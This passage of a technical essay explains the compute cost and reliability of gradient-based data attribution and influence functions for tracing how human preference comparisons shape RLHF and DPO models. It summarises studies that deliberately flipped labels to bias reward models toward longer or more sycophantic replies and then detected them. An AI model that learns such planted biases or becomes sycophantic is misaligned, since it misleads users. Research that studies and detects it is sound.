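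Storing these gradients is much harder than computing them. Training computes them anyway, but adds up the gradients in each batch and uses only the total. *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer* (2026) notes that holding them separately takes memory proportional to the batch size times the number of parameters. Ettinger and colleagues used batches of 128 comparisons for Olmo 3. At 14 gigabytes per gradient, holding one batch's gradients separately would take 1.8 terabytes.

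Often a developer only needs to know how far two gradients point the same way. Their dot product, which is the sum of the products of matching entries, measures this. For one token in one layer, the gradient's entries are the products of each number in the layer's input with each number in the error signal coming back through the network. For example, a token with input (1, 2) and error (3, 1) has gradient entries 3, 6, 1 and 2, and a token with input (2, 1) and error (1, 1) has entries 2, 1, 2 and 1. The dot product of these gradients is 6 + 6 + 2 + 2 = 16. Multiplying the dot product of the inputs (4) by the dot product of the errors (4) gives the same answer without building either gradient. In a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, this takes about 8,200 multiplications instead of 16.8 million.

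*Data Shapley in One Training Run* (2024) used this shortcut to score examples while training GPT-2 small (124 million parameters). The simplest scores added very little to the training time, and a more detailed version roughly doubled it. Building each gradient in full was more than 30 times slower. These scores divide up the effects of the steps in one particular run, so unlike standard Shapley values, they do not require training on every subset of the data.

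The shortcut helps less with long texts, because it stores an input and an error for every token. By Liu and colleagues' formula, it saves space on a layer of that size only when the text is shorter than 2,048 tokens, and many reasoning models' replies are longer than that.

It also requires knowing which replies to explain before the pass begins. Explaining a new reply later takes another pass, which is another 11 H100-hours for OLMo 2, though many replies can share one pass. Storing the gradients would avoid recomputing them, but each question would then require reading 5.3 petabytes, which takes six days at 10 gigabytes per second, so recomputing them is quicker. Researchers who do store gradients compress them heavily first, but reading them back can still take most of the query time. In one of *LoRIF*'s tests on GPT-2 small, loading compressed gradients took 96% of an existing method's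 query time.

### The curvature matrix

A gradient shows how hard a comparison pushed on each parameter. How far the finished model would move without that push also depends on the curvature of the loss on the rest of the data, meaning how sharply the loss bends around its lowest point. With a single parameter, the movement is approximately the gradient divided by the curvature. Removing a comparison with a gradient of 0.2 moves the parameter by 0.02 if the curvature is 10, and by 2 if the curvature is 0.1. So a comparison with a small gradient can affect the model more than one with a large gradient, if it pushes in a direction where the curvature is low.

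With N parameters, changing one changes the best value of the others, so the curvature is a matrix with N rows and N columns. For 7 billion parameters, the matrix has 4.9 × 10¹⁹ entries and takes up 98 exabytes, or 98 billion gigabytes. Only half of it needs to be stored because it is symmetric, but that half would still fill about 2.5 million hard drives.

Dividing by the curvature now means inverting the matrix. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (2017) says that forming and inverting it takes on the order of nN² + N³ operations. For OLMo 2, N³ is 3.4 × 10²⁹, about 20 billion times the number of operations in one gradient pass. A cluster of 100,000 H100s would need about 270 years to do this.

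The curvature matrix can be very large even after the gradients are compressed. *LoRIF* gives the example of a single layer of GPT-2 small whose gradient has been compressed sixteenfold, to about 147,000 numbers. The curvature matrix for that layer still takes more than 80 gigabytes at four bytes per number.

An influence estimate needs only the product of the inverse curvature matrix and one gradient, not the whole matrix. The 2017 paper shows how to approximate this product by repeatedly multiplying the curvature matrix by a vector. Each multiplication takes a number of operations proportional to nN and can be done without building the matrix. All practical influence functions for language models rely on some approximation.

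### What a frontier laboratory can afford

The table applies the same assumptions to OLMo 2, which has 7 billion parameters, and to a trillion-parameter model in which every token uses every parameter. Both calculations use 378,000 comparisons.

| Task | Grows with | 7 billion parameters | 1 trillion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute every gradient once | N × T | 11 H100-hours | 1,600 H100-hours |
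| Store one gradient | N | 14 gigabytes | 2 terabytes |
| Store every gradient | n × N | 5.3 petabytes | 756 petabytes |
| Store the curvature matrix | N² | 98 exabytes | 2 million exabytes |
| Retrain without each comparison, one seed | n × N × T | 4.2 million H100-hours | 600 million H100-hours |

Computing the gradients once for a set of comparisons costs about as much as one pass of training on them, so a laboratory that could afford the training can afford the gradients. For the trillion-parameter model, the gradients cost about $4,000, compared with $1.5 billion for leave-one-out retraining. The laboratory could not afford to retrain for every comparison or to work with the full curvature matrix. Storing every gradient is expensive but possible at 7 billion parameters, while at a trillion it would take nearly 38,000 hard drives for one modest set of comparisons.

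Published speeds support the estimate for the gradient pass. Liu and colleagues processed 6.9 sequences of 512 tokens per second with a 110-billion-parameter model on four H200 chips, which included computing, compressing and comparing the gradients. At that rate, 378,000 comparisons with two replies each would take about 30 hours, or 120 chip-hours, while the 6 × N × T formula gives 180 chip-hours. Their test used ordinary text rather than preference data, so the agreement is only rough.

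Repeating the pass at several checkpoints multiplies the compute by the number of checkpoints. Five checkpoints would take about 55 H100-hours for OLMo 2, although Li and colleagues also listed this method as infeasible. A gradient method that Goodfire ran on the OLMo 2 set used several checkpoints and took 128 H100-hours.

The compute needed for a gradient pass depends on the stage of training being examined. A pass over the pretraining data would amount to repeating the pretraining, which took 47 days for the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3. Supervised fine-tuning falls between pretraining and human comparisons. The *Olmo Hybrid* reasoning model used 47.6 billion tokens at that stage, 126 times as many as in the OLMo 2 example, and one pass over them would take about 1,400 H100-hours. Human comparisons are a small dataset by these standards, so they are one of the less compute-intensive parts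 of training to examine.

Using gradients takes little computation but gives only an estimate. A gradient describes the effect of a very small change to the model at one moment, whereas removing a comparison can alter every later step of training.

### Low-rank adapters and mixtures of experts

Some developers use low-rank adapters (LoRA) instead of adjusting all N parameters. They freeze the original model and train a small addition to each of its weight matrices. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, a rank-16 adapter consists of two thin matrices with 131,072 numbers in total, 128 times fewer than the original's 16.8 million. At the same ratio, a 7-billion-parameter model would have about 55 million numbers to train.

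All the gradients would then fit in 41 terabytes, and the curvature matrix in 6 petabytes. Inverting that matrix would take roughly 110,000 H100-hours, or under $300,000, so a large laboratory could conceivably do it. But the gradient pass would take only about a third less compute, because the error signal still has to travel back through the frozen parameters. Leave-one-out retraining would also take only about a third less, and is still infeasible.

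These savings come without an added approximation only if the developer trained the model with adapters. If the developer trained all the model's weights, an adapter only approximates that training. For its gradient method, Goodfire trained an adapter on a random 5% of the comparisons and used the adapter's gradients to rank the whole set. Such a ranking may be useful, but it describes how the comparisons affect the adapter rather than the model's full set of weights.

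A mixture-of-experts model has many blocks, called experts, in each layer and sends each token through only a few of them. DeepSeek-V3 uses about 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for any one token. The amount of computation depends on the parameters used, so one gradient pass over 378,000 comparisons would take about 58 H100-hours, compared with 1,060 if the model used every parameter for every token.

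Using only a few experts per token hardly reduces the storage a gradient needs. Suppose each layer has 256 experts and sends each token to eight of them, evenly and independently. After 100 tokens, an expert has only a 4% chance of being unused, and after 1,000 tokens the chance is negligible. The gradient for a whole comparison therefore has entries for nearly all 671 billion parameters, though real routing is less even. The choice of experts also makes the estimates less reliable, because removing a comparison could send a token to a different expert, and a gradient calculated with the original choice does not account for that abrupt change.

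### What is public about frontier models

The largest open models give an idea of the scale. Besides DeepSeek-V3, they include Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, released in 2025, which has about a trillion parameters, 32 billion of them active for each token. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not generally publish the parameter counts of their leading models, though an older paper gives a hint about Anthropic's. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) applied approximate influence functions to pretrained models of up to 52 billion parameters. Because of the computation required, it used models smaller than the one behind the company's assistant.

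Preference training is best documented for the Allen Institute's models. Ettinger and colleagues used 150,000 comparisons for the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 reasoning model, 200,000 for the 32-billion-parameter one, and 260,000 for the smaller model that answers directly. The 7-billion-parameter models trained on 16 to 32 H100s and the larger one on 64 to 128. *Olmo Hybrid* lists 259,922 comparisons, and the model went through them once on 32 chips. The preference set doesn't have to grow with the model. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) gives between 366,700 and 378,300 comparisons for each of the four versions of OLMo 2, although the largest has 32 times as many parameters as the smallest.

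It is unknown whether closed laboratories use similar numbers, because they rarely say how many comparisons people made, how many rollouts the reinforcement learning used, or how much of their computing went to post-training. The public figures may also be a poor guide because the leading recipes now rely heavily on reinforcement learning instead of DPO.

Which methods a laboratory can afford does not depend much on the missing numbers. Suppose a closed laboratory trained a trillion-parameter model on 10 million comparisons, 26 times as many as in the OLMo 2 example. One gradient pass would cost about $100,000, which such a laboratory could easily pay, while leave-one-out retraining would cost about a trillion dollars. The secrecy matters much more for outsiders, because a gradient pass needs both the model's parameters and the comparisons, and they cannot obtain either.

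## Influence functions on preference data

An influence function estimates, without retraining, how deleting a comparison from the training data would change a model. The estimate requires the comparison's gradient, which a laboratory can feasibly compute, and the curvature of the loss, which it has to approximate. Min and colleagues trace the method to work in robust statistics from 1974.

### Deriving the formula

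Let θ stand for the model's parameters and L(θ) for the average loss over n comparisons. Training finds the parameters θ* at which L is lowest, so the gradient of L there is zero. Now give comparison i a little extra weight, ε. Training then minimises L(θ) + ε × loss_i(θ), and at the new lowest point the two gradients cancel (∇ means "the gradient of"):

∇L(θ) + ε ∇loss_i(θ) = 0

Close to θ*, the gradient of L grows in proportion to the distance moved, and the curvature matrix H gives the proportion: ∇L(θ) ≈ H(θ − θ*). Substituting this and solving for the movement gives

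θ − θ* ≈ −ε H⁻¹ ∇loss_i

An output f, such as the log-probability of a reply, changes by the dot product of its own gradient with this movement. Deleting the comparison takes away its weight of 1/n, so ε = −1/n and

change in f after deletion ≈ (1/n) × ∇f · H⁻¹ ∇loss_i

Anthropic instead asks what would happen if one added another copy of the example, which gives the same formula with the opposite sign.

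We can work through a case by hand. Ten contractors compare A and B, and seven prefer B. The reward model has a single parameter, the score gap θ = r(B) − r(A). Its loss is lowest when it predicts that 70% of people prefer B, which happens at θ = 0.847. Take one of the three comparisons that favoured A. The gradient of its loss is 0.7, and the curvature is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. Let f be the predicted share who prefer B, whose slope at this point is also 0.21. The formula gives

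(1/10) × 0.21 × (1/0.21) × 0.7 = 0.07

So deleting the comparison should raise the prediction from 70% to 77%, and retraining without it would give 7/9, or 77.8%. Adding a copy should lower the prediction to 63%, and retraining would give 63.6%. With 1,000 comparisons in the same proportions, the estimate is within a thousandth of a percentage point of the retrained result.

With more than one parameter, the curvature matrix can link a comparison to a parameter that it never pushed on. Suppose a reward model has one weight for length and one for flattery, and learns from 1,000 comparisons. In 500 of them one reply is longer, and in the other 500 one reply is both longer and more flattering. People choose that reply 80% of the time in both groups. Length alone explains these choices, so the best fit puts a weight of 1.386 on length and zero on flattery. At that point

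H = [[0.16, 0.08], [0.08, 0.08]] and H⁻¹ = [[12.5, −12.5], [−12.5, 25]]

We can also delete a comparison from the length-only group in which people chose the longer reply. Its gradient is (−0.2, 0), where the zero is the flattery component. Multiplying by H⁻¹ and dividing by 1,000 gives a change in the weights of (−0.0025, +0.0025). The weight on flattery rises as the weight on length falls because the two must still add up to 1.386 for a reply that is both longer and more flattering. Retraining gives the same numbers to four decimal places. A method that ignored curvature would have estimated no effect on the flattery weight.

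### When the assumptions fail

The derivation makes three assumptions that fit language models poorly: that training reached the lowest point of the loss, that the loss curves upward in every direction there, and that the weights on the data change only slightly.

Developers often stop preference training early because the model performs better that way, so the gradient of L is not zero when training ends. Sometimes the loss has no minimum. If all ten contractors had preferred B, the loss would keep falling as θ grew. Deleting all three comparisons that favoured A creates the same situation. The formula predicts that the share for B rises to 91%, while retraining would keep pushing it towards 100%.

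A network with billions of parameters also has many directions in which the loss is almost flat. Dividing by a curvature close to zero produces unrealistically large movements. The usual remedy is damping, which adds a small number λ to every entry on the diagonal of H. If the curvature in some direction is 0.0001, a λ of 0.01 cuts the estimated movement from 10,000 times the gradient to about 99 times. However, there is no correct value of λ, and the scores depend on the one chosen.

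Li and colleagues defend their use of influence functions by arguing that the loss functions of RLHF are convex, meaning that they curve upward everywhere. The preference loss is convex in the score gap, but the formula requires convexity in the model's parameters, and the loss is not convex in those when a neural network computes the gap.

### Putting in the preference loss

For a reward model, the gradient of the loss on one comparison is

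∇loss_i = −(1 − p) × [∇r(chosen) − ∇r(rejected)]

where p is the probability that the reward model gives to the label people chose. The factor 1 − p makes surprising labels count for more, and the bracket gives the direction of the push.

The output f can be the score of one reply, but Min and colleagues use the loss on a validation set, a small group of comparisons that the developer trusts. A comparison is then harmful if giving it more weight would raise the validation loss. The validation set determines what the search can find. For instance, a set in which the better replies are short exposes labels that favour length.

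Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment*, write out the version for DPO:

∇loss_i = −β(1 − p) × [∇log P(chosen) − ∇log P(rejected)]

The probabilities here come from the policy. The reference model is frozen, so it contributes no gradient and affects only p. If f is the log-probability of a particular reply, the formula estimates how each comparison affected that reply, which is what a micro-level explanation needs.

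A comparison's influence score depends on which checkpoint is used to compute it. DPO starts with the policy equal to the reference model, so p is 0.5 for every comparison. Each comparison's gradient is a vector multiplied by 1 − p. If p rises to 0.95 by the end of training and the vector's length stays the same, the gradient is a tenth as large as it was at the start. A comparison that the policy has learned well can therefore look unimportant at the final checkpoint, even if it changed the policy a lot early in training.

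### Ways to avoid the full curvature matrix

The crudest shortcut treats H as the identity matrix, as if the loss curved equally in every direction and no two parameters interacted. The score is then the dot product of two gradients, which researchers call gradient similarity. Zhang and colleagues use this method, but it would miss the link between length and flattery described above.

Conjugate gradients keep more of the curvature. The method solves (H + λI)x = ∇f for the vector x, where I is the identity matrix, without inverting H. It starts with x at zero and improves it in steps, each of which needs only the product of H with a single vector. The dot product of x with a comparison's gradient then gives the score. Fein and Aranguiz-Dias (2025), in *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning*, applied this to a 1-billion-parameter reward model with low-rank adapters, which left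 about 1.2 million parameters to consider. Every new output needs a new search for x, so their 100 validation comparisons took 100 searches. They also estimated H from a fresh random batch of 20 comparisons at each step. This saves time, but the method is guaranteed to converge only if H stays the same.

EK-FAC ignores all interactions between layers, which leaves one block of the curvature matrix for each layer. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, the exact block would have 2.8 × 10¹⁴ entries. A layer's gradient is built from products of inputs and error signals, so EK-FAC replaces the block with one matrix describing how the inputs vary together and another describing how the error signals vary together, each with 16.8 million entries. It then corrects the curvature along each direction these matrices define. The replacement treats inputs and error signals as independent, which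 they are not. And if the weights for length and flattery were in different layers, EK-FAC would set the 0.08 that links them to zero and miss the effect, just as gradient similarity does.

DataInf, which both Min and colleagues and Li and colleagues build on, approximates the curvature by averaging each comparison's gradient multiplied by itself. The formula calls for the inverse of that average. DataInf instead averages the inverses, because for a single comparison with gradient v the inverse has a simple form:

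(1/λ) × [I − vvᵀ / (λ + v·v)]

The calculation then needs only dot products between gradients. In the example with ten contractors and a λ of 0.01, the inverse of the average is 4.5 and the average of the inverses is 7.6, so DataInf would overstate every effect by about two thirds. This doesn't change the ranking of comparisons when there is one parameter, but with many parameters the ranking can change because the error varies by direction. Min and colleagues note that the worst-case error grows with the square of the number of parameters in a layer, so DataInf suits low-rank adapters better than full models.

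Since these scores depend on dot products, one can also compress the gradients first. Min and colleagues shuffle the 42 million entries of an adapter's gradient, multiply them by random numbers, divide them into about 65,000 equal bins and add up each bin. This shrinks a gradient from 160 megabytes to 256 kilobytes. The random numbers make unrelated terms cancel on average, so the dot products stay roughly the same. The typical error is about 0.4% of the product of the two gradients' lengths. This is small relative to the score of a comparison with a strong effect, but it can exceed the score of a comparison whose gradient is nearly unrelated to the output's.

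### From 52 billion parameters to 110 billion

*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* introduced EK-FAC to influence functions in 2023 and was the first work to apply them to language models of 810 million parameters or more. It studied four models, the largest with 52 billion parameters. The patterns of influence changed so much with model size that the researchers were unsure how far their conclusions applied to the larger model behind Anthropic's assistant, which was too expensive to study. They examined only pretrained models, so their scores concern which texts made a reply part of a model's initial repertoire, not why the finished assistant preferred that reply to another.

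Software has improved a lot since then. Liu and colleagues ran EK-FAC in several libraries on four H200 chips and measured how many 512-token training sequences each could score per second. The Kronfluence library implements the 2023 approach.

| Parameters | dattri-LLM | LogIX | Kronfluence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 337 | 49.9 | 8.3 |
| 7 billion | 83.9 | 24.2 | out of memory |
| 32 billion | 16.1 | 6.9 | out of memory |
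| 110 billion | 5.6 | out of memory | out of memory |

At these speeds, if no reply is longer than 512 tokens, scoring OLMo 2's 378,000 comparisons would take about 2.5 hours with a 7-billion-parameter model and 38 hours with a 110-billion-parameter one. Plain gradient similarity would take 30 hours with the larger model, so using the curvature adds only about a quarter to the time.

But much of the improvement comes from compression. In this test, dattri-LLM and LogIX compressed each layer's inputs and errors to 64 numbers apiece, a kind of compression Kronfluence does not support. When Liu and colleagues compared the libraries without compression on a 410-million-parameter model, dattri-LLM was only 1.6 times as fast as Kronfluence.

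### Finding biased labels

The most thorough application of influence functions to human feedback is by Min and colleagues. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B as a reward model, using low-rank adapters, on 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic's public data on helpfulness. Before training, they planted biases by reversing some labels. In one version they reversed 6.56% of the labels to favour the longer reply, and in another they reversed 4.17% to favour the more sycophantic reply, the one that flattered the user or agreed too readily.

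They then looked for the reversed labels by ranking all comparisons by their influence on a validation set. The validation set for length contained 2,629 comparisons in which people preferred a concise and helpful reply, and the one for sycophancy contained 171 in which people preferred a helpful and objective reply.

Each method was scored by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen reversed comparison above a randomly chosen untouched one. Guessing gives 0.5. Influence functions reached 0.8 for length and 0.711 for sycophancy. Detectors that used the reward model's uncertainty, or the distance between a comparison and the validation set, reached about 0.6. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which judged the replies directly, also caught fewer reversed labels than influence functions at the same rate of false alarms. GPT-4o trailed by 5.3% on length and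 14.8% on sycophancy.

An AUC of 0.711 is still modest when the target is rare. About 626 of the 15,000 comparisons had labels reversed for sycophancy. If the scores of the reversed and unreversed comparisons followed bell curves of equal width, catching half of the reversed labels would require flagging about 3,400 comparisons, and only 9% of those would have reversed labels. That is about twice the rate expected from picking comparisons at random, so the scores help a team that plans to reread the flagged comparisons. Deleting them all unread would mostly remove good data.

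The search also requires knowing what to look for. As few as 50 validation comparisons were enough to find the planted biases, but they had to resemble the training data. Using a validation set from a different public dataset, HelpSteer2, lowered the AUC to 0.620.

Compressing the gradients made the method practical. For 100,000 comparisons, the full adapter gradients would fill 16 terabytes, so DataInf avoids storing them and computes them twice, which took 28.8 hours. Min and colleagues computed and compressed them once in 11.1 hours, then calculated the scores in 92 seconds. The compressed gradients take up 26 gigabytes and can be reused for other questions about the same reward model.

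Planted errors may be easier to find than natural ones, so the researchers also ranked the unaltered comparisons, using the validation set of concise replies. People then reviewed the 100 ranked most harmful and 100 chosen at random.

| | Mislabelled | Correct | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 most harmful | 47 | 38 | 15 |
| 100 at random | 13 | 69 | 18 |

This is good evidence that the scores find bad labels in real data. But the reviewers agreed with the original label in 38 of the 100 flagged cases, so a high score is a reason to check a comparison but doesn't prove that its label is wrong.

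In a final experiment, Min and colleagues simulated an expert and a less skilled labeller who weighted correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity differently. They used influence scores to identify which of the less skilled labeller's 8,218 comparisons helped or hurt the reward model's performance on the expert's 432. Using these scores to adjust the less skilled labeller's weights raised agreement with the expert by 15.8%. The experiment did not test whether real people would change how they label, and it assumed that both labellers would agree on each reply's score for every criterion.

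### Explaining changes in trustworthiness

Li and colleagues applied influence functions to broader model behaviours. They trained three Pythia models and Llama-7B with supervised fine-tuning and then either PPO or DPO, using Anthropic's comparisons about helpfulness and harmlessness. On average, the models got 31% better at recognising unethical actions. However, they also agreed with stereotypes 150% more often, their accuracy on a truthfulness test fell by 25%, and they leaked 12% more private information. Toxicity barely changed.

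Most of the increase in stereotyping and the loss of truthfulness came from supervised fine-tuning, while the privacy leaks came mainly from PPO and DPO. Testing the models before and after each stage was enough to show this. Finding which examples were responsible was harder, and Li and colleagues used influence functions to do it. For each behavior, they paired the model's replies from before and after a stage and used DataInf to estimate how much each training example had contributed to the shift. Because they had trained all the models' weights, they first had to approximate the weight changes with low-rank adapters.

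Li and colleagues summarised each stage with a contribution score, the average of each example's influence divided by the largest influence. These scores are hard to interpret. If 1,000 examples have equal influence, the score is 1. If one example's influence then rises to a hundred times that of the others, the score falls to 0.011, although the total influence has gone up. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a low score usually means a few examples dominate. They also chose comparisons that seemed likely to do harm and found that the scores mostly matched their intuitions. They did not retrain a model without the high-scoring examples, so the study shows how to calculate such scores for each stage of RLHF but does not establish that the scores are right.

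### Pruning preference data

A more direct test is to remove the comparisons with bad scores and train again. Fein and Aranguiz-Dias did this with about 8,500 comparisons between short summaries. Dropping the most harmful 10% raised the reward model's accuracy by 1.5%, which could be due to chance with 1,000 test comparisons. To save computation, they had removed the original posts, so the reward model had to judge summaries without seeing what they summarised.

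Removing the 30% of comparisons that gradient similarity rated most helpful reduced the reward model's accuracy to chance, while removing the 30% that the influence function rated most helpful left it at about 56%. So gradient similarity, which takes less compute because it ignores curvature, was better at finding helpful comparisons, but the influence function was better at finding harmful ones. The two methods largely agreed about the worst comparisons and hardly at all about the best.

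Zhang and colleagues tested whether a high score is desirable. They trained two models of about 1 billion parameters or less with DPO on 5,000 comparisons, sorted the comparisons into thirds by their gradient similarity to a validation set, and continued training separately on each third. The lowest third made the models worse, as expected. The highest third helped at first, but then the models overfitted to a small group of comparisons. The middle third gave the steadiest improvement. A high score means that a comparison resembles the validation set, which is an imperfect sample of what people want.

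Computing these scores for the 1-billion-parameter model took about ten hours on one H100, which Zhang and colleagues consider prohibitive. A forward pass over the same 5,000 comparisons took two and a half minutes, and a gradient needs only about three times the arithmetic of a forward pass. Inefficient software therefore probably accounted for most of the ten hours, and libraries such as dattri-LLM have since cut much of that time.

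For larger models, they replaced the gradients with two quantities that need only forward passes and chose comparisons with middling values of both. An 8-billion-parameter Llama trained on the selected 64% of the data beat its supervised fine-tuned version 84.0% of the time, compared with 77.6% after training on all the data. Filtering with an ordinary reward model gave 82.7%, so most of the gain was possible without influence-based selection. The comparisons came from UltraFeedback, which a language model labelled, not people.

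Different models also benefited from different comparisons, so a list of harmful comparisons made for one model may not suit the next.

### Fragile estimates

Influence functions have a reputation for being unreliable in deep networks. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) warns that current estimates are sensitive to the choice of output and lose accuracy because the loss is not convex, citing *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (Samyadeep Basu and colleagues, 2021).

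They also describe a case in which deleting documents based on their scores worked poorly. Researchers had used EK-FAC to find the documents behind toxic text from a 160-million-parameter model. Deleting the top 10% of documents reduced toxicity by 10% at most. Deleting half of them reduced it by 33%, but made the model markedly worse at predicting ordinary text. Scoring individual tokens worked much better, because adding up the scores by document had hidden useful information. Once the researchers had separated toxic passages from common words that happened to score highly, they could cut toxicity four- to tenfold.

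One reply to the charge that influence functions are fragile is that critics have tested them against the wrong standard. Bau Lab's *Importance of training data points* explains how Juhan Bae and colleagues broke down the difference between influence estimates and leave-one-out retraining. Very little of it came from the mathematical approximation. Most of it arose because the two methods measure different things. Retraining starts from scratch, whereas an influence function estimates the effect of starting from the finished model and adjusting the weight of one example while keeping the model's other predictions close to what they were. Bae and colleagues call this the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF), and influence functions match it closely. The 2023 study of models with up to 52 billion parameters therefore checked its estimates against the PBRF.

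This explains the poor results but doesn't make the estimates more useful for our purpose. A developer who asks which comparisons caused a reply wants to know what the model would have been like if it had been trained without them. An accurate estimate of how adjusting the finished model would change it may be a poor guide to that.

Liu and colleagues provide the best recent evidence of how poorly these methods perform. They used their leave-one-out replays to measure how well each method ranked the training sequences by their true effects. They express this as a correlation, where 1 means a perfect ranking and 0 means no relationship.

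| Method | GPT-2, 124 million | Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | Olmo 3, 7 billion | Time on Olmo 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC, full gradients | 0.66 | 0.43 | 0.40 | 57 minutes |
| EK-FAC, compressed | 0.70 | 0.42 | 0.30 | 2 minutes |
| AdamW-influence, sampled gradients | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.63 | 3 minutes |

A correlation of 0.40 means that, given two training sequences, EK-FAC would pick the more influential one about 64% of the time, if the scores are roughly normally distributed. AdamW-influence would be right about 73% of the time. AdamW-influence follows the update that each example caused, including the optimiser's adjustments, through the remaining steps of the run, so it does not assume that training has converged. This requires information about the optimiser from each step, so a developer has to plan for it before training and cannot apply the method to a finished model without those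 records.

These runs had only 16 updates on ordinary text. I would not expect the correlations to be higher for a full run of preference training, which takes thousands of updates, but nobody seems to have measured them in one.

### Methods that disagree

*On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared 12 methods on seven language models of up to 8 billion parameters. The methods used gradients, the models' internal states, separate text-embedding models or overlap in wording. Rankings from different families of methods had little in common, whereas agreement would have been some reassurance. Even within the gradient family, gradient similarity had a negligible correlation with an influence function that included curvature.

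Schoenegger and Roth argue that this matters less than it seems, because many uses only require knowing which of two examples is more influential. They tested whether the difference between two examples' scores under one method could predict which example the other method would rank higher. It often could when the two methods were gradient similarity and the influence function. They suggest that this kind of agreement explains why such different methods often do equally well in practice.

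The test is easier to pass than it sounds, because Schoenegger and Roth fitted a separate prediction rule for each output, and such a rule works just as well when one method's ranking is the reverse of the other's. Predictions for individual outputs can therefore be strong even when the average correlation is negligible, if the rankings match for some outputs and are reversed for others. A reversed ranking would be a serious problem for someone examining preference data, because the most harmful comparisons would appear to be the most helpful.

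In *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) took the ten training examples that each method ranked highest for a generated sentence, trained a small GPT-2-style model on them for one more step, and measured how much the sentence's probability changed. With a model trained on Wikipedia, random examples changed the probability by 8.8%, examples from TrackStar, a gradient method, by 8.9%, and examples from a simple search for matching words by 57%. TrackStar ran without part of its usual curvature correction, so this is not its best possible result.

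Their own method achieved 78% by using a symmetry in the influence formula. When f is a loss, swapping the output and the training example leaves the value unchanged. The method therefore adjusts the model slightly towards and away from the generated sentence and measures which training examples' losses change most. This requires only forward passes on the training examples, not their gradients. When they retrained models without the top examples for four sentences, removing those chosen by their method did the most damage.

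### From the reward model to the policy

With DPO, all these methods can examine the policy itself, because the policy learns directly from the comparisons. In the classic pipeline, only the reward model learns directly from them. Li and colleagues say that they could not perform the attribution on the language model for PPO, so they calculated influence on the reward model instead. Min and colleagues' scores also describe the reward model's loss.

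A comparison can change a reply's reward with little or no effect on how likely the policy is to write that reply. Under the ideal solution, the same drop in B's reward lowers B's probability much less if the reference model rarely wrote B. A real policy learns only from the replies it generates, so if B never came up in training, the change in its reward might make no difference. And if the comparison had raised the reward of all eight rollouts in a GRPO group by the same 0.1, their advantages would be unchanged, so the comparison would not affect the policy through that group, even if its influence on the reward model were large.

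## Following feedback through reinforcement learning

In classic RLHF, a comparison affects a reply only through a chain of changes. The comparison changes the reward model, which changes the advantages of the rollouts it scores. Those advantages change the policy update, and the updated policy generates the rollouts for the next update. Estimating the comparison's effect on a reply means estimating all these changes and repeating most of the work for every update.

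### From a comparison to an update

Suppose a developer deletes comparison i from the reward model's training data and then runs GRPO. With φ standing for the reward model's parameters, the first update changes as follows:

change in φ ≈ (1/n) H⁻¹ ∇loss_i

change in the reward of rollout y ≈ ∇r(y) · (change in φ)

change in the advantage of y = (change in y's reward) − (average change in its group)

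change in the update ≈ step size × average of [(change in y's advantage) × ∇log P(y)]

The first line is the influence function that Min and colleagues applied to reward models, including its approximations. The second line requires a gradient from the reward model for every rollout, and the fourth requires one from the policy. Eight rollouts for each of the roughly 105,000 prompts behind Olmo 3's reasoning model would make about 840,000 rollouts, while OLMo 2's comparisons contain 756,000 replies.

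The third line is exact for the version of GRPO that only subtracts the group's average. But in PPO the value function also learns from the rewards, so deleting a comparison changes the expected score as well as the actual one. The fourth line leaves out clipping and the adjustments an optimiser makes based on earlier gradients.

The developer also needs to have saved the rollouts. Their text would fill only about 7 gigabytes for 840,000 replies of 2,000 tokens each. But a rollout's gradient depends on the policy that generated it, and saving a 7-billion-parameter policy after each of 1,000 updates would take 14 terabytes.

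A worse problem arises after the first update, when a policy trained without a given comparison would have generated different rollouts to train on. DPO avoids this because it trains on a fixed set of comparisons.

### A small change that alters later data

Suppose a policy starts by giving reply B a probability of 40% and reply A 60%, and its only parameter is the log-odds of B against A. A's reward is 1. B's reward is 2 with a particular comparison and 1.9 without it. Each update uses eight rollouts, a step size of 1 and no KL penalty. If a fraction f of the rollouts are B, the update raises the log-odds by

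f × (1 − f) × (reward of B − reward of A)

The first group contains three Bs, so the log-odds rise by 0.234 with the comparison and by 0.211 without it. B's probability becomes 45.7% with the comparison and 45.2% without it, a difference of 0.6 points when calculated from the unrounded values.

The policy now writes a second group. To compare the policies trained with and without the comparison, we can draw one random number between 0 and 100 for each rollout, use it for both policies, and make the rollout a B if the number is below that policy's percentage for B. Usually both policies write the same eight replies. But if a number falls between 45.2 and 45.7, that rollout is B with the comparison and A without it. This happens in about 4.6% of groups. The table shows what the second update can then do.

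| Bs in second group (with / without the comparison) | B's final probability with it | B's final probability without it | True effect | Estimate that keeps the same rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 / 3 | 51.6% | 50.4% | +1.2 points | +1.2 points |
| 3 / 2 | 51.6% | 49.4% | +2.2 points | +1.2 points |
| 6 / 5 | 50.4% | 50.4% | 0 | +1.1 points |
| 7 / 6 | 48.5% | 49.4% | −0.9 points | +0.9 points |

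When a comparison that raises B's reward also changes the sampled group from six Bs and two As to seven Bs and one A, it ends up making B less likely. The rewards in the new group vary less, so the update is smaller. An estimate that accounted for the change in rewards but kept the recorded rollouts would get the sign of the effect wrong.

Such cases are rare for a single group, but a real update covers many prompts. If the comparison affected 100 prompts this strongly, the chance that every rollout in the next batch stayed the same would be under 1%. *A Snapshot of Influence* (Hu, Wu et al., 2025) warns that errors from ignoring this feedback may compound exponentially from round to round. It also points out that gradients cannot pass through the sampling step, because a rollout switches abruptly from A to B. The average over all possible groups changes smoothly, but measuring it takes many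 runs.

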